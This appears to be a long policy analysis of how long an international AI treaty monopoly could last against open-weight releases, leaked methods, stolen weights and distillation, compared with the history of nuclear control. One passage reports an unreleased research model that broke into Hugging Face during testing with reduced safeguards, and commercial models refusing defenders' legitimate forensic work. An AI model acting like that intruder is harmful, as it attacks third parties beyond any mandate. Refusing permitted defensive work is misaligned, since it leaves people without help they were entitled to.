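An open model that contains a tenth of the required training hardly changes the date, while one that contains 99 per cent saves a small cluster two to four years. This share is hard to measure. A much stronger model may need to be larger, which would waste some of the old training. But a little fine-tuning might bring out a dangerous skill that the open model nearly has, and then its share is close to 100 per cent, regardless of how much compute was originally used to train it.

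If states sign the treaty before anyone has released a dangerous model, non-members can download only models that fall well short of the reserved capability. Kimi K2.5's training compute, for instance, was about 6 per cent of 10^26 FLOP. The shortage of chips still protects the monopoly, and the dates calculated earlier remain roughly right.

If states sign the treaty after the release, any non-member with the few chips needed to run the model already has the capability. The treaty can then create a monopoly only on more advanced capabilities, and non-members now have a stronger base for developing those.

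Which case applies depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A treaty signed now would be too late to confine that skill to the monopoly. But Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous, so a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe could still come in time.

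But it would have to come quickly. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so if governments wait for a closed model to demonstrate a dangerous capability, others may be able to download a model with that capability in less than a year. Under the MIRI draft, registering the smaller clusters alone could take up to two years.

A treaty signed in time could also be undermined if a non-member released a dangerous model. A 16-chip cluster might need years to train such a model, but a state with 10,000 chips could train one much sooner and publish it for every other non-member to use. Even the weakest non-members would therefore wait no longer than it takes the strongest one willing to publish to train the model. At present, the leading open models come from China.

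### Why developers and states release weights

A company can benefit commercially from giving a model away. Businesses that use open models can keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. Commey notes that Meta, which released the Llama models, acknowledges that it benefits from their wide use. A release can also undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company.

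Governments want foreign users to build on their country's technology. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models and the export of American AI systems to allies. China's plan from the same month promotes open-source communities across borders and help for developing countries. For a state with few chips, an open model may be the only AI it can run without a foreign provider. Gomes cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud-computing regions, 30 of which offer AI chips. States with few chips would lose a lot under a ban on releasing open models, so negotiators would have to offer them something in return for signing, such as access to the joint project's models, as Forethought proposes.

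Some developers have moved towards closed models. In April 2026, Ho saw signs of this at Alibaba, and Meta offered its new model Muse Spark only through its own service, although it reportedly planned to release open versions eventually. Others have become more open. The Chinese company Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, opened one after DeepSeek's success in 2025. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Washington debated banning them but decided against it.

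Open models' lag behind closed ones may not stay near its present length, because it depends on the decisions of a few companies. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their weights, the lag would grow at once. That would slow small non-members but leave China's own capability unchanged.

### What a treaty could require

A treaty could forbid members to publish the weights of models above a set level of capability or training compute, and require safety tests for models below it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a version in which developers could share a model more widely as the evidence for its safety grew. Members could also order websites to remove forbidden models, which would make new copies harder to find but wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

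Publishing a model under a licence that prohibits misuse would be a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese users adapted Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited this. They add that, because no common standard exists, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

A treaty cannot impose such a standard on non-members. Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of a Chinese model but can't stop its developer from publishing it. Members could use the inducements that Forethought attaches to its training threshold, and deny AI trade to any state that allows dangerous releases. This might deter a state that depends on imported chips. It would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips, and it could not recall a model already released.

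### When withholding delays the wrong people

Supporters of openness argue that keeping models closed may not protect anyone. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and governments will know less about what those users are doing. Commey makes a more precise argument about delay, using a mathematical model in which attackers and defenders who cannot get the original AI system look for a substitute.

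In this model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Withholding the original gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D).

Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. An open release would raise both shares to 100 per cent, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

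This does not prove that release is better. Release gives the whole capability to opportunistic attackers, who would never have found a substitute. A capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries more because the capability is five times as useful to them. When Commey compared the total benefits and harms for 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing the model with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of cases, giving selected defenders a head start before release in 31 per cent, and permanent control in 18 per cent. The share for permanent control ranged from 8 to 32 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so these figures are not conclusive.

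A treaty's drafters can check whether this condition holds. A treaty that denies chips to non-members and prevents releases makes λ_S smaller, so withholding a model does delay adversaries. If a comparable model is already available for download, adversaries have a substitute, and withholding another one mostly deprives defenders. The case for openness is therefore much weaker before a dangerous release than after it. It is also weaker in biology than in software, where defenders can respond faster.

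Closed models can refuse to help defenders, as happened in July 2026. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the evidence as hacking material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later found that the attack was mainly the work of one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

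Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, but that model did not have to be available to everyone. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted model on their own secure systems, or get special access from a provider when an attack occurs. A joint body could offer both without publishing its weights, although each copy it handed out would also need guarding.

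## Allowing for leaked research, stolen models and training on a rival's outputs

A joint body can lose control of what it has built even if it refuses to publish its weights. Outsiders may learn that a new approach works, learn the method itself, steal the weights, or train their own model on the joint body's outputs.

### What each leak is worth

A non-member that learns an approach works can stop testing the alternatives, even without instructions for it. This can save a lot of compute, because AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A leaked method lets the non-member skip more experiments and also reduces the compute needed for the final training run, though the non-member still has to supply the chips for that run. Training on a stronger model's outputs also reduces the compute needed, because a model learns faster from that model's worked answers than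 from ordinary text.

A non-member that steals a model's weights does not need to train the model itself. It gains as much as it would from an open release. Other non-members gain nothing unless the thief shares the weights, and the treaty's members may not notice that their monopoly has ended.

The next table gives rough estimates for a state with 1,000 H100s. The reserved capability would take 10^26 FLOP with the joint body's methods. The state's own methods are a third as efficient, and it spends nine tenths of its compute on experiments. The table assumes that news of a success lets it drop half of those experiments, and that training on outputs cuts the compute for the final run to a third.

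| What leaks | What the state saves | Years at 1.5 times a year | Years at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| The model's outputs | Two thirds of the final run | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| News that the approach works | Half of the experiments | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| The complete method | All experiments and two thirds of the final run | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| The weights | Everything except the chips to run the model | 0 | 0 |

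The table shows the years until the final run starts. The run takes another year unless the state has the weights. The table leaves out the tenfold yearly rate because that rate already includes much of what companies gained from one another's ideas and outputs. Counting those gains again as leaks would make the monopoly look weaker than it is.

A single leak brings the date forward once. A lasting source inside the joint body would shorten the wait more, because the non-member could then improve at the joint body's pace. In the example, a state that obtained the complete method once and then improved 1.5-fold a year would wait 4.6 years. If it kept receiving methods that improved threefold a year, it would wait 1.7 years.

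### Following a rival without its method

Two cases suggest how much a rival can do when it knows little more than that a system has been built. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold using roughly half the compute. They knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or the innovations in its training. RoseTTAFold came fairly close, scoring about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.

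The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Anson Ho, who reviewed both cases, had heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were probably longer than these.

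A joint body could keep its successes quiet for longer than a company with products to sell, but not indefinitely if it used its best AI in public, for instance to repair software or police the treaty. Even then, far fewer groups could act on the news that a run of 10^26 FLOP had succeeded than could train a model like RoseTTAFold, for which academics needed only 64 chips for four weeks.

### Training on a rival's outputs

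In the strict sense, distillation means training a small model on the probabilities a stronger model assigns to all possible next words. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, and people now also call training on that text distillation.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (some 4 billion tokens) produced with R1. The table gives results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total.

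| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model's score was 97 per cent of R1's on MATH and 83 per cent of R1's on GPQA. The smallest model still did well on MATH, but its score on AIME was almost two thirds lower than R1's. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

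The saving in compute also depends on the test. Without distillation, a Qwen model would have needed several times more pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times more on MATH. Broader evidence suggests a saving closer to the GPQA figure. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill. A group that wants help with one kind of weapon therefore has more to gain from distillation than a state that wants a general-purpose rival to the joint body's AI.

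In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of training on the outputs. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

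By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since the first disclosure, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. If so, a joint body could not make its outputs safe to share just by refusing dangerous questions.

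How much these campaigns helped is disputed. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and wrote that it made development significantly faster and cheaper. They inferred this largely from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of effort than of results. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5, which came out months after the first version of R1.

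Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. Developers use a rival's answers mainly to start off post-training, especially in a field that is new to them. They then spend a long time filtering data and training by trial and error, and this later stage accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation is useful but not the main reason for Chinese progress.

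The two sides disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only the month before K3 came out. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but had little time to benefit from it.

Both the accusers and the accused have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the accusations are meant to hold China back. A decision by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is more informative. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that the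 company's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that distillation saves time but that a large company can manage without it.

### Whether leaks can close a tenfold gap

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho asked whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more, because the ratio stays at ten to one if both sides halve their costs.

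The poorer developer could try to invent better methods faster, but Ho expects the richer side to innovate faster, if anything. Experiments need compute, and some of the best methods give their full benefit only at scale. The richer companies can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google both had plenty of compute when they developed modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that guide large training runs. Still, scarcity gives the poorer developer a reason to save compute, and it can gamble on ideas that would be expensive to try in a much larger run.

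Copying the leaders costs less than inventing, but developers still have to pay for training. A developer that understood a rival's invention on the day of release might still need three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copied ideas have evidently not replaced their own research. Large laboratories can also copy smaller ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

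Distillation favours the poorer side more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in general use, and reasoning skills still require a lot of trial-and-error training. Ho's overall answer was "probably not", unless there is a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

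These savings matter more when the compute gap is smaller. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. If China pooled its chips in one project and distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of three to five, most of that gap would disappear. The ratio is unlikely to stay this small, given Nvidia's much larger output, but a government might be able to concentrate its chips in a way that Z.ai and MiniMax cannot.

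Ho's question is also about competing at the frontier. When the danger is a fixed capability, it doesn't help the monopoly that its own researchers benefit from the same ideas. If methods improve threefold a year, a threefold saving from distillation lets the non-member reach that capability one year sooner, however far ahead the joint body is by then.

### What a monopoly could close, and what it would open

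A joint body doesn't depend on customers, so it could withhold its best models from the public. There is some evidence that withholding models helps prevent distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. But companies that distill models had other strong ones to learn from, and might have tried harder without them. When Z.ai tried to distill the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable, safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to models they thought were less protected, including another American company's. Under a monopoly, no other supplier would have models at the highest level.

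Access to models is one of the main things a treaty can offer states that stay outside, but it could also let them collect outputs to train their own models. Forethought's plan promises access to non-members that stay below the threshold. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 4 billion tokens used to distil R1 would take 400,000 exchanges. Alibaba's campaign, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, could have collected them in about three hours. Even a country limited to 10,000 exchanges a day in total could collect them in 40 days.

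Strict limits on use are therefore a weak protection. Offering outsiders an older or narrower model would be safer, since they could distil only what that model can do. The same caution is needed with companies in member states. A cap on training compute covers the operations used to train the student but not those used to train the teacher, so a company could stay within the cap and still acquire some of the joint body's abilities.

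Members could also punish states or companies that distil without permission, but this has drawbacks. Lawfare reports that the US government planned in June 2026 to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist and then held back. Such measures affect the whole trade relationship between the two countries. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies.

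Keeping methods secret depends on the people who know them, which is why the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about even a few researchers moving to a non-member. At present, the movement of researchers favours the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, adjusted for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

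A treaty could reverse this. It would close or shrink the companies' frontier projects, and the joint body might not hire everyone who lost a job. A government could outbid most employers for a few dozen of these people. Their knowledge would go out of date as the joint body's research advanced, so the risk should be greatest in the first years. Barnett points out that there are so few leading researchers that a state would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed, which helps the treaty's members.

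The joint body would have to trust more kinds of people than a company does. Its staff would come from several states, and some might feel more loyal to a government than to the project. Members would also want to check what the project was doing, and every inspector or auditor who learned enough to reassure them would know something a rival could use. A similar conflict arose on a small scale when METR reviewed Anthropic's research and the company redacted much of the most informative evidence. MAGIC's rule that each employee sees only part of the work would limit what one person could give away, but it would also make the project harder to inspect.

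Two incidents from October 2026 suggest that intruders can reach an AI company's business information more easily than its model weights. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights. That month, researchers at the security company Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

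Nobody is known to have taken a model in either incident. But a recording of executives or a set of internal messages could reveal which approaches work, and in the earlier example that knowledge alone brought the date forward by more than a year and a half. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often such leaks happen, and a successful theft of weights might never become public.

### Adding the routes together

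An assessor has to combine all these risks into one estimate. Commey gives each route a yearly rate at which it delivers a usable substitute for the original model. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the rates add up:

λ = λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3 + …

The earlier formulas for the average wait and the chance of success then apply to the total. Suppose the rate is 0.10 a year for stolen weights, 0.15 for leaked methods and 0.25 for distillation. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

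| Routes open to the non-member | Total yearly rate | Average wait | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 2 years | 39% | 92% |
| Leaked methods and distillation | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 33% | 86% |
| Stolen weights and leaked methods | 0.25 | 4 years | 22% | 71% |
| Stolen weights only | 0.10 | 10 years | 10% | 39% |

Closing the largest route, distillation, raises the average wait from two years to four. Making theft of the weights impossible adds only half a year, because the other two routes stay open. Rates also add across countries, so if ten non-members each had an independent rate of 0.05 a year, the average wait until one of them succeeded would again be two years.

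The rates must be for obtaining a working model, not for the leak itself. A state that obtains a method still has to train a model, and Commey notes that the durations of successive steps add. When a non-member needs several things at once, such as chips and a method, it has to wait for whichever arrives last. The simple formula omits these delays, so it overstates the chance of success in the first months.

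It also ignores the non-member's own progress. If the state would reach the capability without any leak after *T* years, the average wait becomes

(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ.

In the earlier example, *T* is 5.8 years with threefold yearly progress, including the year that the final run takes. Cutting the total leak rate from 0.50 to 0.10 then lengthens the average wait from 1.9 years to 4.4. With 1.5-fold progress, *T* is 13.9 years, and the same cut lengthens the wait from 2.0 years to 7.5. Good security therefore gains the monopoly the most time when outsiders' methods improve slowly.

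The assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful. One disloyal employee might pass on both the methods and the weights, and a political crisis could lead a government to step up all its efforts at once. Closing one route may also push rivals towards the others, as happened when Z.ai changed its target. If closing the distillation route in the table made the other two 50% more productive, their combined rate would be 0.375, and the average wait would rise to 2.7 years instead of four. Leaks can also reinforce one another, because stolen weights are more useful to a state that has hired people who know how to improve the model.

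The joint body's security would affect all the routes together, and outsiders could not be sure how good it was. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year. The average rate is still 0.5, but the average wait rises to 5.6 years, because good security would protect the monopoly for a decade on average. The chance of losing the capability within the first year is still 34 per cent, almost as high as before.

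## Checking the estimate against the history of nuclear control

After the Second World War, states negotiated over a treaty monopoly on nuclear technology but failed to agree. The United States held a monopoly on the bomb for four years, and officials tried to forecast how long it would last. Enriching uranium later became far cheaper. An assessor can therefore compare the estimates for AI with what happened to the US monopoly and to the controls that followed it.

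### The plan for an Atomic Development Authority

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium enriched in its rare isotope uranium-235. In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a single international body control both. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, this Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run every plant that could make bomb material. States could still operate small research reactors under licence.

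The drafters, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would fail as long as rival states ran dangerous plants, because an inspector would have to tell whether a lawful mine was secretly diverting ore. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign. They also thought nobody could hide the whole effort "from the mine to the bomb", and suggested watching electricity supplies, because enrichment plants used a lot of power. The proposals for an AI monopoly apply similar reasoning to chips.

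President Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch to present to the United Nations. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Baruch added sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards. The Americans refused because they feared that others would keep building weapons in secret.

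Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls its failure "overdetermined", because the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. The dispute over who should give up what first would be just as hard to settle for AI. Forethought's design, in which the United States is a founder and China may join later, is open to the same objection that the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan.

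Even if everyone had signed, the Authority would soon have been in trouble. Its drafters assumed that uranium was scarce and enrichment plants had to be enormous, but by the 1950s prospectors had found much more uranium and engineers were learning to build much smaller plants. The drafters had partly prepared for such surprises. They wanted the Authority to lead the world in research so that it would be the first to learn of a new danger and could extend the controls.

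### Forecasts of the American monopoly

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. Few American officials had expected the monopoly to end so soon. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, the director of the American bomb project, predicted as the war ended that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought it never would. By July 1948 intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The CIA records that they repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test. They repeated it again more than three weeks after the test, just before Truman announced that the test had taken place. According to the National Security Archive, the analysts were paying little attention to scientific intelligence.

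In July 1948, the analysts expected the nuclear monopoly to last another five years, but it lasted only 14 more months. The same proportional error would shorten a predicted wait of four years to less than a year.

Groves had doubted that Soviet industry could support such a project. The analysts had some evidence of slow progress. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* mentions that the slow progress seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. But the analysts overlooked evidence to the contrary. CIA agents had obtained details of a process for making pure calcium at a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany. Pure calcium is used to extract uranium metal from ore.

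Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. A design that was known to work let Soviet engineers skip many alternatives, but they still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them one or two years. If so, the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb before the forecast date of 1953 even without spies.

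This is only one case, and it concerns a great power determined to catch up, so it is most relevant to a treaty that leaves out China. Anyone assessing such a treaty should give real weight to dates well before the central estimate, especially if that estimate assumes the rival is industrially weak.

### How the centrifuge made enrichment plants smaller

Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are chemically identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in weight. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

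American scientists tried centrifuges during the war but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped solve this problem by using a better bearing, then repeated the work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

The size of a plant depends partly on the separation factor α of each stage. This is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched gas that leaves the stage, divided by the same ratio in the depleted gas. In an ideal plant, each stage multiplies the ratio of the two isotopes by √α. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent, so the plant has to multiply the ratio by about 1,300. The number of stages this takes is

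2 × ln(1,300) / ln α.

Gaseous diffusion has a separation factor (α) of at most 1.004 and needs about 3,600 stages. A centrifuge with an α of 1.5 needs about 35. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a consistent range of 30 to 40 for early machines.

Centrifuges also use far less energy. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* compares the electricity each method needs per separative work unit, the standard measure of how much enrichment a plant does. The last row of the table comes from a 1960 Union Carbide study that the National Security Archive (2012) published. Union Carbide was a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission.

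| Measure | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh | World Nuclear Association |
| Power use per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts | Wood and colleagues |
| Power for a small secret weapons plant | Hundreds of megawatts or more | 4 megawatts | National Security Archive |

In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp on how the scale of enrichment changed. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a building the size of a school cafeteria, powered by a single diesel generator.

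Inspectors could no longer rely on a plant's size and power use to reveal it. Wood and colleagues explain that a centrifuge plant gives off too little heat for infrared cameras to detect, and that the traces of gas it leaks can't be detected more than a few kilometres away. The operators of a declared plant that makes fuel for one commercial reactor could also begin switching to weapons-grade uranium within days, and the plant could produce enough for dozens of bombs a year. Similarly, a non-member with a large data centre for running lawful AI models could start a forbidden training run before anyone had time to respond.

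The centrifuge thus shows how a better method can weaken controls on large facilities, but it improved much more slowly than AI algorithms do in the estimates. Early centrifuges used about a tenth as much power as gaseous diffusion, according to Time's *Science*, and reaching a fiftieth took decades more. At Ho's tenfold yearly rate, the compute needed for an AI capability would fall fiftyfold in about 20 months. Even at a threefold rate, this would take only about three and a half years.

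Some expected gains in enrichment never arrived. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. AI methods can disappoint too, but developers can test many of them in days or weeks, so a failed idea delays them less.

### Why so few states built bombs

Centrifuge technology spread widely. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied its development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of these countries had managed it with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". An American team of no more than 15 people built a working set of linked centrifuges in 15 months in the early 1960s.

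Theft helped some countries. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company, and used them to build a plant in Pakistan. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya and supplied North Korea. The United States tried only half-heartedly to slow Pakistan down because it had other priorities in the Cold War.

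Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that an advanced industrial country would need about eight years to build a centrifuge plant for weapons on its own, and five if it knew something of the American work. A less industrialised country would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. These savings are similar to the one in the earlier AI example, where a leaked method saved a non-member with 1,000 chips about three years out of six.

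Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than could have. In 1960 American officials thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four states had them in 1963, and nine have them today. Officials had earlier overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, and they then overestimated how many other countries would follow.

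Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that most capable states preferred good relations with the United States and others to a weapon they did not urgently need. Many were content to know that they could build one later. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of this restraint to the great powers, which protected states that complied and threatened those that did not. Kemp says a few other states failed because they could not manage a research programme well enough, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

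The formula for catching up with an AI monopoly estimates when a non-member could reach a capability, but the nuclear record suggests that many states would not try. That restraint would probably be weaker for AI, because a country can do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost, while advanced AI would be useful in most industries. Alliances and the fear of sanctions also do little to restrain a criminal group.

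### How the controls adapted

Governments responded to the spread of nuclear technology by adding controls one at a time. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their restrictions. Iraq later exposed a gap in inspections. It began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and, with help from German engineers, tested a modified Urenco design shortly before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been visiting the sites Iraq declared, but learned the extent of its secret work only after the war.

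The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared sites. It applies only to countries that accept it. Iran hid its centrifuge programme for more than 15 years, until outsiders revealed it in 2002. Iran then signed the protocol but did not ratify it. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006 and later imposed sanctions. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

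These measures left the knowledge of how to build centrifuges intact and did not detect every weapons program. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that South Africa developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected. But controls, sabotage and technical difficulties together slowed progress. Iran received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not test a complete set of 164 linked machines until 2006.

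Governments had time to adapt nuclear controls because the technology developed slowly. Union Carbide warned about secret centrifuge plants 37 years before the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. The parties to an AI treaty would have to respond to comparable changes within a few years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that bomb material cannot be copied. Khan's customers received drawings and parts, but each still had to build and run a plant to enrich its own uranium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and can give copies to any number of others at almost no cost. Nuclear history is therefore a reasonable guide to the theft of methods, since the thief must still train a model, but a poor guide to stolen or published weights.

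In other respects AI should be easier to control. Uranium turned out to be widespread, while a single company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. They add that AI, unlike nuclear technology, may naturally concentrate in a few hands.

Getting ahead may also stay valuable for longer in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, extra bombs add little to its security, and this helped Washington and Moscow agree to limit their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. A joint body and its rivals might therefore keep competing long after a nuclear arms race would have slowed.

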